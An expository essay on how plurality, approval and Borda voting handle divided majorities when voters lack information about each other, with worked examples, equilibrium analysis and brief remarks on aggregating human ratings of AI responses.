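# Plurality, approval and Borda voting when voters do not know each other's preferences, and their use in choosing among AI behaviours

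## The divided-majority problem and three ways to count votes

The divided-majority problem is a failure of vote counting that can arise when a group chooses among three or more options. Most members agree on which option is worst but disagree about which is best. They split their votes among the options they find acceptable, while a smaller group votes together for the remaining one, and the option that most people like least wins. This cannot happen with two options, because everyone who dislikes one has the same alternative to vote for. Jean-Charles de Borda, one of the founders of voting theory, described the problem in 1784, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, it remains the most pervasive problem with the most widely used voting rule.

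In the 1912 US presidential election, the Republican vote split between President William Howard Taft, who took 23.2% of the popular vote, and his predecessor Theodore Roosevelt, who ran for a new party and took 27.4%. The Democrat Woodrow Wilson won the presidency with 41.8%. These figures are from the Wisconsin Historical Society's *That's The Ticket*.

If the Roosevelt and Taft votes had been combined in each state, Wilson would have lost 25 of the 40 states he carried and won only 162 of the 266 electoral votes he needed, according to a tally by Teaching American History, an educational website. In *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, the economist Granic (2016) makes the stronger claim that an absolute majority of voters preferred either of the other two major candidates to Wilson. That is plausible, but the returns do not establish it. Roosevelt and Taft together won only 50.6% of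 the vote, and each ballot recorded only one choice, so it is unknown how many Roosevelt voters preferred Wilson to Taft.

### Ballots and yardsticks

The 1912 ballots used **plurality voting**, in which each voter names one option and the option named most often wins. The ballot does not record what the voter thinks of the other options.

Under **approval voting**, each voter marks every option they accept, and the option with the most marks wins. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn gave the first formal analysis of the rule in 1978. The rule doesn't set how many options to mark, so each voter must choose a threshold of acceptability. Two people with the same ranking can therefore cast different approval ballots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you can't work out a person's approvals from their ranking, or their ranking from their approvals.

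In a **Borda count**, each voter ranks all the options. An option earns one point for every option ranked below it, and the highest total wins. With four options, first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0. Of the three ballots, this one takes the most effort to fill in, especially when there are many options and several look alike.

Comparing the rules requires a standard that does not depend on any of them. The usual one comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and opponent. A **Condorcet winner** is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. It may be no one's first choice. A **Condorcet loser** is an option that loses to every other option in such a vote. Some sets of preferences contain neither, but a divided majority always comes with a Condorcet loser, because more than half of the voters put the same option last and therefore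 prefer any other option to it.

The winner under each rule also depends on how people fill in their ballots. A **sincere ballot** never puts a less preferred option above a more preferred one. A **strategic ballot** is one that a voter chooses for its effect on the result, given what they expect others to do. A voter with a strict ranking has exactly one sincere ballot under plurality and one under Borda. Under approval voting, the same voter has several, one for each place they could draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable options, so an approval ballot can easily be both sincere and strategic. Voters who know nothing about the others' preferences have little basis for choosing a strategic ballot.

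### Seven voters and four options

Granic designed an electorate for laboratory elections in which participants earned money according to which option won. Seven voters choose among four options, and each voter gains 100 units if their first choice wins, 80 for their second, 60 for their third and 40 for their last. The bottom row gives **welfare**, the sum of all voters' gains from the chosen option.

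| Voters | Ranking | Gain per voter if A wins | if B wins | if C wins | if D wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A > D > C > B | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | B > D > C > A | 40 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | C > D > A > B | 60 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Welfare | | 440 | 460 | 500 | 560 |

Four of the seven voters rank B last. They are the divided majority, with two ranking A first and two ranking C first. Everyone ranks D second. If all seven vote sincerely, the counts are as follows.

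| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Approval, each voter marks one option | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Approval, each voter marks two | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | D |
| Approval, each voter marks three | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | C and D tie |
| Borda | 8 | 9 | 11 | 14 | D |

In head-to-head votes D beats B by 4 to 3, and it beats both A and C by 5 to 2. So D is the Condorcet winner, though nobody ranks it first. B loses to each of the others by 4 to 3 and is the Condorcet loser. The plurality tally has the two extremes exactly the wrong way round, with the Condorcet loser on top and the Condorcet winner at the bottom without a single vote. The group pays for it too, since a win for B yields 100 units less in total than a win for D. (B is not the costliest winner, as it happens. That would be A, which is the last choice of three voters and the first of only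 two.)

An option's Borda score also equals the total number of votes it receives across its head-to-head contests, which is 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 for D and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 for B. D wins under both Condorcet's test and Borda here, but Condorcet's test depends on how many contests an option wins, while the Borda score also depends on the margins.

The outcome is harder to predict under approval voting because it depends on how many options each voter marks as well as on their preferences. That number can only be learned by observing real voters. If all seven mark only their favourite, B wins, as under plurality. If all seven mark two options, D wins with seven marks. Granic writes that D also wins when everyone marks three, but C is then on all seven ballots too, so C and D tie. If some voters mark one option and others two, B always has 3 marks and D gets one from each voter who marks two. D then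 wins outright if at least four voters mark two options, and ties with B if three do. With fewer, B wins.

The majority can defeat B by **compromising**, a form of strategic voting in which voters rank an acceptable option above their favourite to stop a worse one from winning. Under plurality, they do this by voting for the acceptable option. If all four vote for D, it wins by 4 to 3 and each of them gains 80 instead of 40. All four have to do it, since three votes for D would only produce a tie with B. They would also all gain more than under B if they voted together for C, which would give 100 to two of them and 60 to the other two, or for A, which would reverse those gains.

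To settle on D in particular, though, a voter has to know that the others rank it second, and sincere plurality ballots don't show this. A voter who sees only the tally learns that B has 3 votes, A and C have 2 each, and D has none, so D looks hopeless. D already leads in the first sincere Borda count, or in an approval count where most people mark two options. This is the main reason to expect the choice of rule to matter more when voters don't know one another's preferences, and Granic's uninformed groups seldom elected D by plurality.

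Strategic ballots can also do damage. Under Borda, the typical strategy is **burying**, which means ranking a strong rival below its true place in one's preferences to lower its score. Suppose the two supporters of C submit the ranking C, A, B, D. D drops from 14 points to 10, but the points they take from D must go to other options, and B rises from 9 to 11, level with C. If a random draw breaks the tie, the two voters have given up a certain 80 for an even chance of 100 or 40.

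Granic chose the numbers so that D would be the Condorcet winner, the sincere Borda winner and the option with the highest welfare. Earlier experiments mostly used three options, two equally good ones favoured by the majority and a bad one favoured by the minority, so any group that avoided the bad option had also found a best one. With D added, a rule can avoid B and still miss the best option by selecting A or C.

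In other elections, the standards themselves conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters in which one candidate beats each of the others head to head, the closest by 11 to 10, but loses the Borda count by 38 points to 44. Philosophers and economists still disagree about which of those two candidates should win. Sincere approval ballots can elect the Condorcet winner where plurality would not, but they can also elect someone else, even the Condorcet loser.

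### What the voters may not know

"Uncertainty" can mean at least three different things in this literature, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

**Preference uncertainty** is voters' ignorance of what the other voters prefer. Granic's uninformed participants knew exactly what each option was worth to them, but knew nothing about the other six voters except the results of past elections. Granic complains, with some justification, that work on divided majorities had usually assumed that voters know each other's preferences. Voters who don't know them need information about the other voters, which a poll or an earlier vote can supply if the ballots record more than first choices.

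Voters may also be unsure of their own preferences. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) describes voters with only partial information about the options, whose own ranking is "not immediately clear" to them. Its examples are a presidential candidate whose performance in office nobody can yet judge and a policy whose effects are unknown. Each voter has a private hint about the state of the world and votes based on it. The vote aims to find the option that the majority would favour if they knew the facts. Voters might still disagree at that point, because people can prefer different options given the same facts.

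Voters may also be uncertain about which option is in fact better, which assumes that there is a right answer and that they share an interest in finding it. A jury is the standard example. Condorcet's jury theorem, as *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (2025) recounts it, shows that people with incomplete information can reach the correct decision by majority vote with high probability. In practice, this uncertainty overlaps with uncertainty about one's own preferences, because people who do not know what a policy will do may not know whether they want it. Once the facts are known, however, voters who only wanted the right answer will agree, while voters with different preferences may still disagree.

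A majority can also split partly because its members have imperfect information about which of two options is better. In *One Person, Many Votes*, Bouton and Castanheira (2012) analysed this problem in an election where a minority backs a third option that the majority considers strictly worse than the other two. In a 2008 draft, they distinguished majorities whose members want similar things but have opposite information from majorities whose members have opposite preferences. For the first kind, they showed that approval voting has a single equilibrium (a pattern of voting from which no voter gains by departing alone), and that it gives the result the voters would have reached with all the facts and full coordination.

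Under plurality, such voters can pool what they know only by splitting their votes, but splitting them gives the minority's option its chance to win, as Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer describe in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*.

That is a strong result for approval voting, but it applies to voters who would agree if they knew more about the options. Among the seven voters above, the supporters of A and the supporters of C would still disagree, because they gain from different things. They lack knowledge of each other, so we cannot use the theorem to predict how they will mark their ballots.

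AI developers face this question when they ask many people to rate a model's candidate responses, or principles for how it should behave, and must turn the ratings into one choice. A person who rates alone does not see what the others prefer. If most raters dislike one response but divide their first choices among several good ones, the disliked response can win or lose depending on how the developer counts. The other kinds of uncertainty can also be present. For example, someone comparing two answers to a medical question may have a clear favourite without knowing which is correct.

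## What theory says about voters who do not know how others will vote

A single ballot affects the result only when two options are nearly tied. A voter's best ballot therefore depends on how much they prefer one option to another and how likely those two are to be nearly tied. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) uses this idea to compare plurality, approval and Borda voting. The best ballot also depends heavily on whether voters have any expectation about how others will vote.

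### The best ballot

Suppose a voter gains u_i if option i wins, and their ballot gives that option v_i points. For any two options i and j, let p_ij be the **pivot probability**, the chance that a single vote decides between them. Giving i more points than j shifts the result from j towards i, and we can take the size of the shift to be proportional to the difference in points. The voter's expected gain from that pair is then

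p_ij × (v_i − v_j) × (u_i − u_j).

Adding up all the pairs and collecting the terms that contain v_i gives

expected gain = Σ_i v_i × R_i, where R_i = Σ_j p_ij × (u_i − u_j).

R_i is the value to this voter of one extra point for option i. It is high if i is likely to be in a close race with an option the voter likes much less, and negative if i is likely to be in a close race with an option the voter likes more.

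R determines the best ballot under each rule. Plurality voters give their one point to the option with the highest R. Approval voters can give a point to as many options as they like, so they approve every option whose R is positive. Borda voters have to hand out a fixed set of points, so they rank the options from highest R to lowest.

A voter's favourite can never have a negative R, because no option is better, and their last choice can never have a positive one. So nobody should vote for their last choice under plurality, and approval voters should always mark their favourite and never their last choice. Granic found the same limits for his seven voters by ruling out ballots that can never do better than some other ballot. For the options in between, the sign of R depends on the pivot probabilities.

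The derivation ignores ties among three or more options and treats a ballot's effect as proportional to its points, which is only roughly true. Neither simplification matters much in a large electorate, but ties are common among seven voters, so the formula is an approximation there.

### Total ignorance

A voter who knows nothing about the others has no reason to think one pair of options likelier to be close than another. All the pivot probabilities then equal some number p, and with m options the formula reduces to

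R_i = p × m × (u_i − average u).

The order of R now matches the voter's own preferences, so plurality voters vote for their favourite and Borda voters rank sincerely. Approval voters approve every option they prefer to a winner picked at random.

For Granic's voters the average gain is 70 units, so all of them should approve their first and second choices, which are worth 100 and 80. D, which everyone ranks second, therefore wins under approval. D also wins under Borda, but plurality elects B. Of the three rules, total ignorance is harmful only under plurality in this electorate.

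The prediction for Borda depends only on the rankings, but the prediction for approval also depends on the size of the payoffs. Granic's payoffs lead voters to mark their top two options, which helps D more than any other cut-off would. If the second choice were worth 65 instead of 80, it would fall just below the new average of 66.25, so everyone would mark only their favourite and B would win. If the third choice were worth 75 instead of 60, everyone would mark three options and C would tie with D.

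This sensitivity is only partly a flaw. With second choices worth 65, a win for D would yield 455 units in total, less than the 460 from B or the 500 from C, so D would no longer be the best choice for the group. Rankings alone would not reflect that change. The economist Semin Kim showed that when the options look alike in advance, and the voters do too, some rule that uses the strength of preferences outperforms every rule based only on rankings, while still giving voters no reason to lie.

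### How fragile is sincere voting?

Treating every pair as equally likely to be close is a very specific belief about the other voters. In *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, Majumdar and Sen (2004) studied how much depends on this belief. Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility requires that a truthful ranking maximise every voter's expected utility, given the voter's beliefs and assuming that everyone else is truthful. This must hold for all utilities that fit the ranking, whether the voter prefers their first choice to their second slightly or strongly.

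Their positive result assumes that voters' rankings are independent of each other and that every strict ranking is equally likely. Mishra (2014), in *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms*, sets out what the voting rule itself must satisfy:

- It always returns a single winner.
- It is neutral, so renaming the options makes no difference.
- It satisfies elementary monotonicity: if an option wins, and one voter then moves it up one place without changing anything else, it still wins.

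Under any such rule, truthful ranking is optimal. Mishra notes that plurality and Borda both satisfy elementary monotonicity. They meet the other two conditions only if they break ties without favouring any option by name, for example by following the ranking of one voter chosen in advance.

The negative result also assumes independence, but with what Majumdar and Sen call generic beliefs instead of equal chances. Beliefs are generic if no voter assigns exactly the same total probability to two different sets of combinations of the others' rankings. Almost all independent beliefs meet this condition. Suppose there are at least three options, voters may hold any strict ranking, and the rule always elects an option that everyone ranks first. Then truthful ranking is optimal for every voter only under a dictatorship, where one voter's favourite always wins.

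*Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs* (Halpern, Li and Procaccia, 2023) calls the positive result "extremely brittle" for this reason. That describes the theorem fairly, but it makes sincere voting sound less robust than it is for most individual voters. A slight change in beliefs gives someone a reason to lie because the theorem includes voters who are almost indifferent between their first and second choices. Granic's voters have a clearer preference between the two. Under plurality, one of A's supporters would do better by voting for D only if close races between D and something worse were more than 7/3 times as likely as close races involving A. Mishra also points out that generic beliefs require a different distribution for each voter. The negative result, at least as stated, therefore does not apply to someone who sees the other voters as interchangeable.

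A more realistic departure from total ignorance is to assume that people take their own preferences as a clue to everyone else's. Halpern and colleagues studied voters who think that, other things being equal, their own favourite is more likely than any rival to be ahead. Plurality gives such voters no reason to lie. In an example with three options, where voters believe that rankings close to their own are the most common, Borda gives them a reason to lie however many voters there are. Every other rule that assigns fixed points to places in a ranking also does so if there are enough voters. The formula for R suggests that this is because these voters expect their own top two choices to be the main rivals, and in a race between those two, points for the second choice hurt the first.

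Halpern and colleagues count this in plurality's favour. But among Granic's voters, honest plurality ballots elect B. When a majority is divided, a rule can make honesty optimal and still pick a poor option.

### Plurality voting once expectations form

Polls and earlier results give voters some idea of which options are in contention. Myerson and Weber define a voting equilibrium as a situation in which voters act on their preferences and their perceptions of which races are close, and the result confirms those perceptions. At least one such equilibrium always exists, and under plurality there are usually several.

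If Granic's voters expect A and B to be the only serious contenders, C's two supporters vote for A, because they gain 60 if A wins and 40 if B wins. A then beats B by 4 to 3 and C and D get no votes, so everyone's expectation was correct. The same happens if the voters expect any other pair to be the serious contenders.

| Expected contenders | Votes | Winner | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 to 3 | A | 440 |
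| B and C | 3 to 4 | C | 500 |
| B and D | 3 to 4 | D | 560 |
| A and C | 2 to 5 | C | 500 |
| A and D | 2 to 5 | D | 560 |
| C and D | 2 to 5 | D | 560 |

This is the strategic version of Duverger's law, named after the French political scientist Maurice Duverger, who observed that plurality elections favour two-party systems. Voters desert options they expect to lose, which makes those options lose. B never wins, because it loses every head-to-head race. But D, the Condorcet winner, gets no votes in three of the six cases, and if voters settle on A and B, A wins and the group is worse off than if B had won.

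The voters' preferences don't determine which pair they settle on. If they start out ignorant and vote sincerely, anyone who uses the first count to judge which races are close will leave out D, so R for D stays near zero and D continues to get no votes. In a large electorate, small differences in the expected count greatly affect these judgements. Bouton and Castanheira model the chance of a near-tie as shrinking exponentially as the electorate grows, at a rate that can differ between pairs. If the rates for two pairs differ by 0.01, then with 10,000 voters a near-tie in one pair is about 10^43 times as likely as in the other.

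The majority can also stay split between A and C if the two are level, since neither faction knows which should give way. Myerson and Weber found an equilibrium of this type, in which three candidates receive votes. According to Bouton and colleagues, the political scientist Mark Fey objected in 1997 that it requires demanding assumptions about what voters know and is unstable. In Granic's small group it isn't an equilibrium at all. Leaving out their own ballot, each of A's supporters sees 3 votes for B, 2 for C and 1 for A, and would do better by voting for C, which would bring C level with B. C's supporters have the same reason to switch to A. If all four switch at once, A and C still have two votes each and B wins again.

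In Myatt's (2007) model, voters learn about the candidates' popularity from imperfect sources. Some of the weaker challenger's supporters switch to the stronger one and others stay, which Myatt considers closer to real election results than all of them switching.

### Approval voting and the temptation to withhold

Approval voters who want to stop B don't have to abandon their favourite. Each can mark A, C and D, and if all four majority voters do this, those options get 4 marks each and B gets 3. B loses, but the other three tie, so the ballots don't determine which of them should win.

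If D is not on the ballot and the majority voters all mark both A and C, those two tie with 4 marks each. A's supporters can break the tie by not marking C, which leaves A with 4, B with 3 and C with 2. C's supporters can likewise break it by not marking A. But if both factions do this, A and C have 2 marks each and B wins with 3.

The political scientist Jack Nagel called this the Burr dilemma, after the US presidential election of 1800. Each member of the Electoral College cast two equal votes. Thomas Jefferson's party gave its votes to both Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, and the two tied. Bouton and Castanheira argue that this outcome can't be an equilibrium in a large electorate. If everyone in the majority marks both of its options, the minority's option is far behind, and a single ballot is much more likely to decide between the two leaders. Voters then have a good reason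 to mark only the one they prefer. They note that the Electoral College was small and subject to party discipline. By their argument, the tie would break up, but the factions could still withhold so many marks that the minority's option wins.

The economist Jean-François Laslier proposed the leader rule for approval voters in a large electorate. Voters mark every option they prefer to the expected winner, and they also mark the expected winner if they prefer it to the expected runner-up. They compare the other options with the leader because a mark for a trailing option is most likely to matter in a close race between that option and the leader. The resulting ballots are sincere because voters never mark an option while leaving one they prefer unmarked.

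Suppose Granic's voters expect D to win and B to come second, which would be the first-round result if they voted in total ignorance. Supporters of A and C mark their favourite and D. B's supporters now mark only B, because they prefer B to D. D gets 4 votes, B gets 3, and A and C get 2 each, so the expectation holds, but D's margin is much smaller than in the first round.

This works for any electorate with strict preferences in which the count confirms the expected leader and runner-up. Voters mark the leader if they prefer it to the runner-up, and they mark every other option they prefer to the leader. Since the leader gets more marks than the runner-up, a majority prefers the leader to the runner-up. The remaining options get no more marks than the runner-up, so a majority also prefers the leader to each of them, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

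The rule needs a clear leader, though. If everyone marks only their favourite in the first round, B leads with 3, and A and C tie for second. In the next round, the majority marks all three alternatives to B, and those three tie at 4.

Its central assumption also has a problem. Marking two options on one ballot makes their totals rise and fall together, and Bouton and Castanheira show that the race most likely to be tied may therefore not be between the top two. In a slightly simplified version of their example, 55% of voters rank X first, 5% rank Y first and 40% rank Z first. X's supporters mark both X and Y, while the others mark only their favourite. Y wins with 60%, ahead of X with 55% and Z with 40%.

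Under the leader rule, X's supporters should stop marking Y, but they do better to keep marking it in Bouton and Castanheira's model, where turnout is random. Every ballot that marks X also marks Y, so X can catch up with Y only if none of Y's own supporters votes. With 1,000 expected voters, the chance of that is around e^−50. The chance of a near-tie between Y and Z, where marking Y helps to defeat Z, is also tiny, at around e^−20, but vastly larger. In this equilibrium, approval voting fails to elect X even though more than half the electorate ranks it first.

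### Borda and burying

Borda voting tempts voters to misreport their preferences in a different way. Suppose seven voters rank X > Y > Z, seven rank Y > X > Z, and one ranks Z > X > Y.

| Ballots | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 22 | 21 | 2 | X |
| Y's seven supporters bury X | 15 | 21 | 9 | Y |
| Both groups bury their rival | 15 | 14 | 16 | Z |

Z looks hopeless in the sincere count, so only the race between X and Y seems to matter. For Y's supporters, R is then negative for X and close to zero for Z, so their best ballot puts Z in the middle. Only two of them need to vote this way for Y to beat X by 21 to 20. X's supporters have the same incentive, but if all seven voters on each side rank Z second because they expect it to lose, Z wins, even though 14 of the 15 voters like it least.

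Burying makes Z win here only because the fifteenth voter supports Z. If that voter had ranked X > Y > Z and everyone had buried their rival, X would have beaten Z by 16 to 15. This fits a result by Christian Basteck on strategic voting with three options. If all voters agree on which option is worst, Borda elects whichever of the other two the majority prefers. That condition never holds when a majority is divided, because the minority likes the option the majority wants to avoid.

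Granic's group is vulnerable in this way. Borda is the only one of the three rules under which he found that B can win in equilibrium if no voter casts a ballot that is never better than another. Suppose A's supporters rank the options A, B, C, D, C's supporters rank them C, B, A, D, and B's supporters vote sincerely. Then B gets 17 points, C 11, A 8 and D 6, and no single voter can change the winner. This outcome seems unlikely to last if voters see the totals and can respond, because the majority would notice that B was a threat and rank it last.

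### Rewarding first choices or punishing last ones

Borda's weakness is in some ways the reverse of plurality's. Scoring rules for three options can give 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for last. Plurality sets s at 0, Borda is equivalent to s = ½, and s = 1 gives negative plurality, in which each voter votes against one option. In *Comparison of scoring rules in Poisson voting games* (2002), Myerson compared the equilibria that these rules produce when turnout is random and follows a Poisson distribution. He called rules near plurality "best-rewarding" and those near negative plurality "worst-punishing".

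Best-rewarding rules can shut out an option that everyone likes only because voters don't see it as a serious contender. Worst-punishing rules remove such equilibria, but they may keep an option that everyone dislikes in contention, because voters trying to punish its rivals have to give their points to another option.

*Comparison of Scoring Rules in Poisson Voting Games* also covers a case very close to the divided majority, in which two of the three candidates hold the same position. If voters treat those two alike, the result matches majority rule only under scoring rules that strike a balance between rewarding and punishing. We can check this for the rules above. Suppose the majority is indifferent between X and Y, half of it puts each of them first, and everyone in it puts Z last. The minority puts Z first and divides its middle places evenly between the other two. If the minority's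 share of the electorate is z, then Z scores z, while X and Y each score (1 − z + s)/2. Z wins if

z > (1 + s)/3.

Just over a third of voters can elect Z under plurality, while negative plurality requires more than two-thirds. Borda requires more than half, as would a straight vote between two positions. Approval voting gives the same result as Borda if the majority marks both X and Y.

This is good evidence that Borda and approval suit divided majorities better than plurality does, if voters are indifferent between the two similar options. Voters who prefer one of them are again tempted to bury the other under Borda or withhold approval from it under approval voting.

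### When voters are unsure which option is better

So far, all the voters have known what each option is worth to them. Bouton and Castanheira's result in favour of approval voting concerns a majority whose members disagree because they have different information. The result depends on the details of their model, which the 2008 draft sets out.

Either X or Y is better, but nobody knows which before the vote. Majority voters get 1 if the better one wins, 0 if the other one wins, and −1 if Z wins. Each of them privately leans towards X or Y, and more of them lean towards X when X is the better option than when Y is. The minority always votes for Z.

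Under approval voting, majority voters mark either the option they lean towards or both. They have two reasons to mark both: Z might win, and their own leaning may be wrong. If X is far ahead of Y, voters who lean towards X can be fairly sure that X will win if it is better, but they worry that Y won't win if Y is better, so they mark Y too. When X and Y are roughly level and Z is well behind, both reasons are weak, and voters go back to marking one option. The incentives to mark one option and to mark both balance at only one point, so there is only one equilibrium.

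In one of their examples, 40% of voters support Z, 36% lean towards the better of the other two options and 24% lean towards the worse. If everyone marked a single option, Z would win. In equilibrium, 57% of the voters who don't support Z mark both of the other options, so the better option wins with 49.7%, ahead of the worse one with 44.5% and Z with 40%.

Majority voters mark both X and Y *more* often when they are better informed. If 48% of voters lean towards the better option and 12% towards the other, about 86% of the majority marks both, because the gap between X and Y would otherwise be too wide. The better option then gets 58.3% and the other 53.2%. If Z's supporters make up only 25% of voters and the leanings are 45% and 30%, nobody needs to mark both.

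Plurality has at least three equilibria in the same model. In two of them, the majority unites behind X or behind Y, which beats Z but ignores what voters know about which of the two is better. In another, majority voters divide according to their leanings. If those leanings are in the ratio of 36 to 24, a minority of more than 37.5% almost certainly wins in a large electorate. No single voter can change this result by switching alone, even if the majority would gain by moving together to one option.

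Bouton and colleagues extended the comparison to electorates of any size, including small committees, and found that approval can always give the majority strictly higher welfare than plurality. They conjectured, but could not prove, that the equilibrium is still unique. When all voters have the same interests, a simpler argument supports a weaker conclusion. The voting pattern that is best for everyone is always an equilibrium, since nobody can gain by deviating from it. Approval voters can cast any ballot that plurality voters can, so their best equilibrium is at least as good as the best one under plurality, though they may not reach it.

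Bouton and Castanheira also considered majority voters with fixed preferences, meaning that no evidence would change their minds about X and Y. If the minority supporting Z is 40% of the electorate, a single good equilibrium is no longer guaranteed once a fixed faction behind either X or Y exceeds about 2% of the electorate. If the minority is 20%, the limit is 20%.

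## What each rule picks when every ballot is sincere

If all voters are sincere, the result depends only on their rankings and, under approval, on how many options they mark.

### Condorcet losers

A sincere Borda count can never elect a Condorcet loser. An option's Borda score is the total number of votes it gets in head-to-head contests with the other options. Suppose n voters rank m options. Each option has m − 1 contests, and the two options in a contest share n votes, so the average score is n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in every contest, so its score is below average. Some other option must score above average, so the Condorcet loser can't win.

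With Granic's seven voters, the options average 10.5 points and B gets 9. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner scores above the average, so it can't finish last in a Borda count, though it may not finish first.

Borda never picks the option that a majority ranks last, however that majority ranks the other options and however many options are on the ballot.

Plurality offers no such guarantee, as B's win with three votes out of seven showed. Approval doesn't either, and a single extra mark can make the difference. Kamwa (2019), in *The Condorcet Efficiency of the Preference Approval Voting*, gives an example with nine voters:

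| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | X > Y > Z |
| 1 | X > Z > Y |
| 2 | Y > X > Z |
| 1 | Y > Z > X |
| 2 | Z > Y > X |
| 1 | Z > X > Y |

Each option is the favourite of three voters, so under approval voting all three tie if everyone marks only their favourite. If just one of the voters who rank Z second also marks Z, Z wins with 4 votes, even though it loses head-to-head to both X and Y by 5 to 4. If everyone marks their top two options, Y, the Condorcet winner, wins with 7.

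In some other electorates, a Condorcet loser wins when everyone marks two options, so marking more options isn't always safer. But a divided majority can always block its last choice by marking every other option.

### The case against Borda

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) criticises a common AI training method that in effect runs a Borda count. It illustrates the problem with five people choosing a colour, three of whom rank Blue > Red > Green and two Red > Green > Blue.

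| Rule | Blue | Red | Green | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 2 | 0 | Blue |
| Approval, each voter marks one option | 3 | 2 | 0 | Blue |
| Approval, each voter marks two | 3 | 5 | 2 | Red |
| Borda | 6 | 7 | 2 | Red |

Borda elects Red even though a majority ranks Blue first.

The best argument for Blue is that it beats Red by 3 to 2, under both plurality and Borda, if we take Green off the ballot. Removing Green doesn't change how anyone ranks Blue and Red, and Green was never a serious contender, since all five voters prefer Red to it. It seems wrong that Red should win only because Green is on the ballot.

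*Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) shows that an organiser can make any option the Borda winner, unless there is another option that everyone already prefers to it. The organiser does this by adding enough carefully chosen options that everyone likes less than something already on the ballot. Suppose the organiser adds Navy, and all five voters rank it directly below Blue. Blue now wins with 11 points, ahead of Red with 9, Navy with 6 and Green with 4. Adding Navy doesn't change the plurality result, because nobody ranks it first. A near-duplicate that does attract first choices can change that result, though. If one of Blue's three supporters preferred Navy, Blue would only tie with Red.

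The best argument for Red is that a majority vote treats slight and strong preferences alike. In *Approval Voting*, the economist Robert Weber imagines an election in which just over half of the voters slightly prefer one candidate and the rest strongly prefer the other. He argues that people would want the second candidate to win if they didn't yet know which group they would be in. No rule can achieve this in a single two-way election if all voters vote in their own interest. But with three options, a ranking gives some hint of how strong a preference is. Red's two supporters rank Green between Red and Blue, while Blue's supporters rank Red directly below Blue.

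Which colour is better for the group depends on how much Blue's supporters like Red. Suppose everyone gains 100 units from their first choice and nothing from their last. Blue then yields 300 in total, and Red yields 200 plus its value to Blue's three supporters, so Red is better if each of them values it at more than 33. Borda elects Red even if they value it at 1. Under approval voting, Blue's supporters would also mark Red if they valued it at more than 50 and knew nothing about the other voters' preferences. Approval therefore wrongly elects Blue when they value Red at between 33 and 50, but otherwise elects the better colour.

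The case for Red also depends on why Green is on the ballot. If the options are unrelated, a gap of two places usually reflects a stronger preference than a gap of one. If Green is a near-duplicate of Red, or someone added it to help Red, the larger gap is little evidence of a stronger preference. Nehring's remedy is a variant of Borda that weights each head-to-head contest by the share of voters who rank the opponent first. Contests against Green then get zero weight because no voter ranks Green first, and Blue wins. Among Granic's voters, the variant still elects D.

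Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, tried to settle the dispute by measuring the lead that each choice disregards. In the colour example, majority rule picks Blue and disregards Red's lead of 1 point out of 7 (14%), while Borda picks Red and disregards Blue's lead of 1 vote out of 3 (33%). Majority rule therefore disregards the smaller lead. They found that, on average, majority rule did better than Borda, and plurality did better than majority rule.

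But this compares a share of points with a share of votes, and there is no reason to think the two are on the same scale. In Granic's example, the measure favours B over D, because choosing D disregards B's lead of 3 first choices to none, or 100%, while choosing B disregards D's lead of 1 vote out of 4, or 25%. Since B is the Condorcet loser and D is the best option for the group, the measure is a poor guide when a majority is divided.

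### Ordinal admissibility

Supporters of Blue and supporters of Red could still agree on a weaker requirement, that the winner be ordinally admissible. In Nehring's terms, one option ordinally dominates another if a majority prefers it to the other and it also gets more votes than the other against every third option. An option is **ordinally admissible** if no other option dominates it. A dominated option is hard to defend, because the option that dominates it does better both in the direct comparison and in every indirect one.

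A Condorcet winner is always admissible, since an option that dominated it would beat it head to head. A Borda winner is also always admissible, because an option that dominated it would get more head-to-head votes in total and so a higher Borda score.

Plurality can elect an inadmissible option, and it does so with Granic's voters. It elects B, which D dominates because D beats B head to head and gets 5 votes against each of A and C, where B gets only 3. D doesn't dominate A or C, because each of them gets 4 votes against B, the same as D. B is therefore the only inadmissible option of the four.

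Nehring gives a more general example, in which every voter ranks the same option second, and their first choices divide evenly among three or more others. The shared second choice dominates all the rest, but no rule that only elects someone's first choice can select it, which rules out plurality with or without a run-off. Nehring also shows that, among rules that assign fixed points to each place, only Borda always elects an admissible option. Approval can fail to do so, since it elects B if all of Granic's voters mark only their favourite.

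Blue and Red are both admissible, so the criterion doesn't settle the dispute over the colours. Blue beats Red head to head, but Red gets 5 votes against Green and Blue gets only 3.

### How often each rule finds the Condorcet winner

Researchers usually calculate such probabilities under one of two assumptions. Under impartial culture, each voter independently draws a ranking at random. Under impartial anonymous culture, every possible division of the electorate among the rankings is equally likely, which makes lopsided electorates much more common. The table gives results for three options and a very large electorate in which nobody is indifferent.

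| | Plurality | Borda | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, impartial culture | 75.7% | 90.1% | 75.7% |
| Elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, impartial anonymous culture | 88.1% | 91.1% | – |
| Elects a Condorcet loser, impartial culture | 3.4% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Elects a Condorcet loser, impartial anonymous culture | 2.8% | 0% | – |

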